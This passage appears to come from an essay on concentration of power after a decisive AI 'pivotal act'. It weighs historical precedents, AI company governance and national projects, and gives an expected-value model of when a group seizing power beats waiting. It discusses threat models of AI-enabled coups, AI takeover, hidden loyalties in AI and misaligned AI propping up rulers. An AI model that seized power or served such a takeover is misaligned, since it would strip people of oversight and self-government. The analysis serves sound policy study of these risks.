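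The precedent is partly reassuring, because the United States alone had the atomic bomb for four years and did not use it to take over the world. But its advantage was far from decisive, since it had only a handful of bombs in 1946 and the Soviet army was already in the middle of Europe. Its record on sharing power was worse, and shows that a leader's promise may not bind whoever comes next. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that their countries would keep working together on atomic energy after the war, but in 1946, after Roosevelt's death, Congress passed a law that restricted the exchange of atomic information, even with Britain.

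Russell's opinions also show why it is risky to entrust one country with lasting power. In 1945 he thought that American supremacy was the best realistic hope for peace. By the mid-1960s, after the Cuban missile crisis and the start of the Vietnam War, he considered the United States the main obstacle to peace. If Washington had followed his earlier advice, the government he came to oppose would have inherited control of the world's weapons.

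### Do governments give emergency powers back?

Political scientists have better data on a more ordinary kind of temporary power, the state of emergency. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to decline while a state of emergency was in force. That increase is relative, so if the usual risk of decline were 4% a year, the risk during an emergency would be 7%, and most democracies would still not decline. The declaration may not be the cause, since wars and economic crises can damage a democracy without one, and a leader who already plans to weaken the courts may use a declaration to do it.

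The rules on emergency powers seem to affect how much harm follows a disaster. Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt report in *Emergencies* (2022) that human rights suffered more after natural disasters in countries where the government could easily declare an emergency. They also found that, among disasters of similar severity, more people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power. They had not expected this, and thought the most likely explanation was that governments were using disasters as a pretext to gain power.

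American law shows how a limit on emergency powers can weaken. A 1976 act let Congress end a national emergency by a simple majority in each house. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could not overrule the executive in this way, so ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes a two-thirds vote in each house. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution. An emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force in 2025.

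Even people who seize power by force sometimes give it up. In *Coups and Democracy* (2014), Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans found that most successful coups before 1991 led to lasting rule by the plotters or their allies, while most after 1991 led to competitive elections within five years. They attribute the change to pressure from Western governments after the Cold War, because the countries that depended most on Western aid held elections soonest.

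None of these cases involved superintelligence, and all of the rulers depended on other people. Where they returned power, there was usually a court, an electorate, an army or a foreign donor that could have punished them for keeping it. After a successful pivotal act, there might be nobody left who could punish the group. The data therefore probably make the group's promise to return power look more reliable than it would be.

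### Can an AI company bind itself?

A company could try to restrain itself before it has this much power. OpenAI's founders gave control of the company to a nonprofit board whose duty was to humanity, not investors. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire him and his staff. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

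A law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from worries about product safety. The firm also found that the board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors may therefore have been wrong to dismiss him, but they had the legal power to do so and still could not keep him from returning.

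The employees decided the outcome because the company could not run without them. If AI had been doing their work, the dispute would have depended on whose orders the AI followed. That could have helped the board as easily as Altman, but either way the employees would have had no say.

OpenAI also limited how much its investors could earn. The first investors could make up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The limit was meant for a future in which AGI made the company enormously rich. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control as well. It agreed to keep the nonprofit in control the following May, only after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the final arrangement, from October 2025, the nonprofit has about 26% of the shares and still appoints the company's directors, but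 OpenAI dropped the limit on investors' profits before it had the wealth the limit was meant for.

Anthropic has a different arrangement, which Fortune described in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) after the company filed to go public that October. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, and the seven co-founders jointly hold that share through a holding company. Each has promised to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

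This protects Anthropic well against shareholders who want it to take more risks for profit, but does much less to protect the public from Anthropic. The trustees could use their majority on the board to replace a chief executive, though they might meet the same resistance as OpenAI's directors did. The founders' control depends on how many of them stay, not on how dangerous the technology is or what voters want. The trust's power has no end date, but its rules can change. No board has ever had to remove an executive who commanded more force than the government, and Forethought points out that company governance was neither designed nor tested for political power.

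### Would a national project be safer?

Governments are more used to holding dangerous power than companies are. Forethought argues that the possibility of the first AGI project becoming a world government is a reason for an elected government to lead it. A company's AI would probably obey its chief executive, or a board that answers to a few shareholders. Voters can remove a president, and democracy is the best method of controlling political power that anyone has tried. The state would probably intervene before a private company became too strong, and a project it took over in a hurry might have worse safeguards than one it had planned.

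However, an elected leader already has an army. Barnett and Scher rated their US National Project as worse than light regulation on the risk of bad lock-in. They also describe the opposite failure, in which fear of abuse stops the government from using its AI at all. The steps needed to make the world safe might also be too invasive for the public to accept. But they also see advantages in having fewer separate developers, because the government could slow or stop the work more easily. If it decided its own plan was too dangerous, it could redirect the project to enforcing a halt.

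Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted the United States to race ahead partly because he feared that superintelligence could make a totalitarian regime permanent. Rendall and colleagues share the fear but reply that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

The best argument for merging the Western companies into one project is that they would stop racing each other. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts this but argues regulation could achieve some of the same benefit. One project would have more money for security and fewer systems to protect. But it would be a more tempting target, and China might respond by merging its own projects and speeding up.

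It is clearer that merging the projects would concentrate power. Several companies can check one another's systems, and they have to sell their best models to keep up, so everyone else gets access to advanced AI. A single project would have no expert rival to expose a hidden loyalty in its AI and no commercial reason to share its models. The government could order it to share and set up independent checks, but a later government could cancel the order. Forethought concludes, with a lot of uncertainty, that centralising would probably do more harm than good. That conclusion depends on its view that merging the projects would not greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover, and someone who disagrees with that view could reasonably conclude the opposite.

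Several governments could run a project together, so that if one became authoritarian the others could resist. Forethought favours a coalition of democracies over a project that includes every country, partly because Washington is unlikely to give up as much power as a global project would require. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while extending representation to all of humanity multiplies it again by only about 80. This is a better argument against dictatorship than for leaving out most of the world. Forethought wants countries outside the coalition to receive large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, which might also make them less likely to sabotage the project.

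It also proposes that the coalition's agreement expire after a set number of years, as the first agreement behind the satellite organisation Intelsat did. The United States dominated Intelsat when it began in 1964 and accepted a smaller share of the votes under the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973. But other countries had bargaining power because a worldwide satellite network needed ground stations on their territory. A coalition would have to make sure each member could still withhold something essential, such as chips or part of the AI's access codes, when the agreement expired.

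### Is domination better than extinction?

Supporters of a pivotal act can accept all of this and still want to go ahead, because people may eventually escape a dictatorship but cannot recover from extinction. Spreading power more widely could also prolong the danger. If ten separate developers each have a 2% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does so within ten years is about 87%. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay about the dangers of a single dominant project, concedes that one project may be the best option, because high safety standards could be harder to coordinate among many.

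Past dictatorships ended partly because dictators died and their supporters deserted them. A ruler with a loyal AI workforce would not need supporters, and the AI could keep enforcing the ruler's wishes after the ruler died. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that an AI might behave better than a human ruler, since current models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. But if an AI had seized power, its training would already have failed in at least one important way. A reader of the LessWrong version said that several people who had previously considered the question concluded that rule by a human would probably still be better.

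A simple calculation shows which judgements matter. Count survival with freedom as 1, extinction as 0, and survival under permanent rule by the group as *d*. Let *s* be the chance that the group's attempt succeeds, *k* the chance that it then keeps its power for good, and *w* the chance that humanity survives in freedom if the group waits. If a failed attempt means extinction, acting is better only if

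*s*[1 − *k*(1 − *d*)] > *w*.

The next table gives the group an even chance of success. The other numbers are illustrations too.

| Chance the group keeps power (*k*) | Value of life under it (*d*) | Acting is better only if *w* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9 | 47.5% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 45.5% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 27.5% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 90% | −0.5 | never |

In the last row, life under the group is worse than extinction, perhaps because the regime causes huge suffering. Someone who thinks permanent rule would be almost as good as freedom can mostly ignore *k*, but for someone who thinks it would be nearly as bad as extinction, *k* matters about as much as whether the attempt works.

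One reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* used a special case of this reasoning. Davidson and colleagues had said that preventing human takeovers would be worthwhile even if they were only a tenth as bad as AI takeovers. The reader replied that a successful human takeover would then be worth 0.9, on a scale where an AI takeover is worth 0 and no takeover is worth 1. On the reader's argument, a human takeover would be better than leaving things alone if the risk of an AI takeover was above 10%, a figure that many people worried about AI would accept.

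The best reply was that *s* and *w* are connected. A human can take over with AI only if the AI hands over the power instead of keeping it. If it does, alignment must have been going fairly well, so an AI takeover was probably not very likely. Suppose the risk from AI was only 5% in the cases where a human takeover would succeed. The takeover would then replace a future worth 0.95 with one worth 0.9. This reply is not conclusive, because a misaligned AI might find it useful to keep a human ruler in place for a while.

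The calculation also assumes that humanity would be free if it survived without the group, but a company or government might build superintelligence anyway and keep the power for itself. In the third row of the table, where *k* is 50% and *d* is 0.1, acting is worth 0.275. If humanity's chance of surviving without the group is 30%, waiting is slightly better, at 0.3. But if half of that 30% would be survival under somebody else's permanent rule, waiting is worth only 0.165, and acting becomes better.

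So a group has to ask whether it is more likely to give up power than whoever would win otherwise, and it is badly placed to answer. OpenAI's founders worried about a dictatorship under Hassabis, and some of them about one under Musk, but none of them is on record as worrying about one under himself. Kokotajlo came to think that even good people in that position would be tempted to abuse their power. Outsiders would have more reason to believe a low estimate of *k* if the group had already given someone else the means to stop it, such as a court or another government with its own access to the AI. The group would then need the agreement of whoever held those means before it could act.
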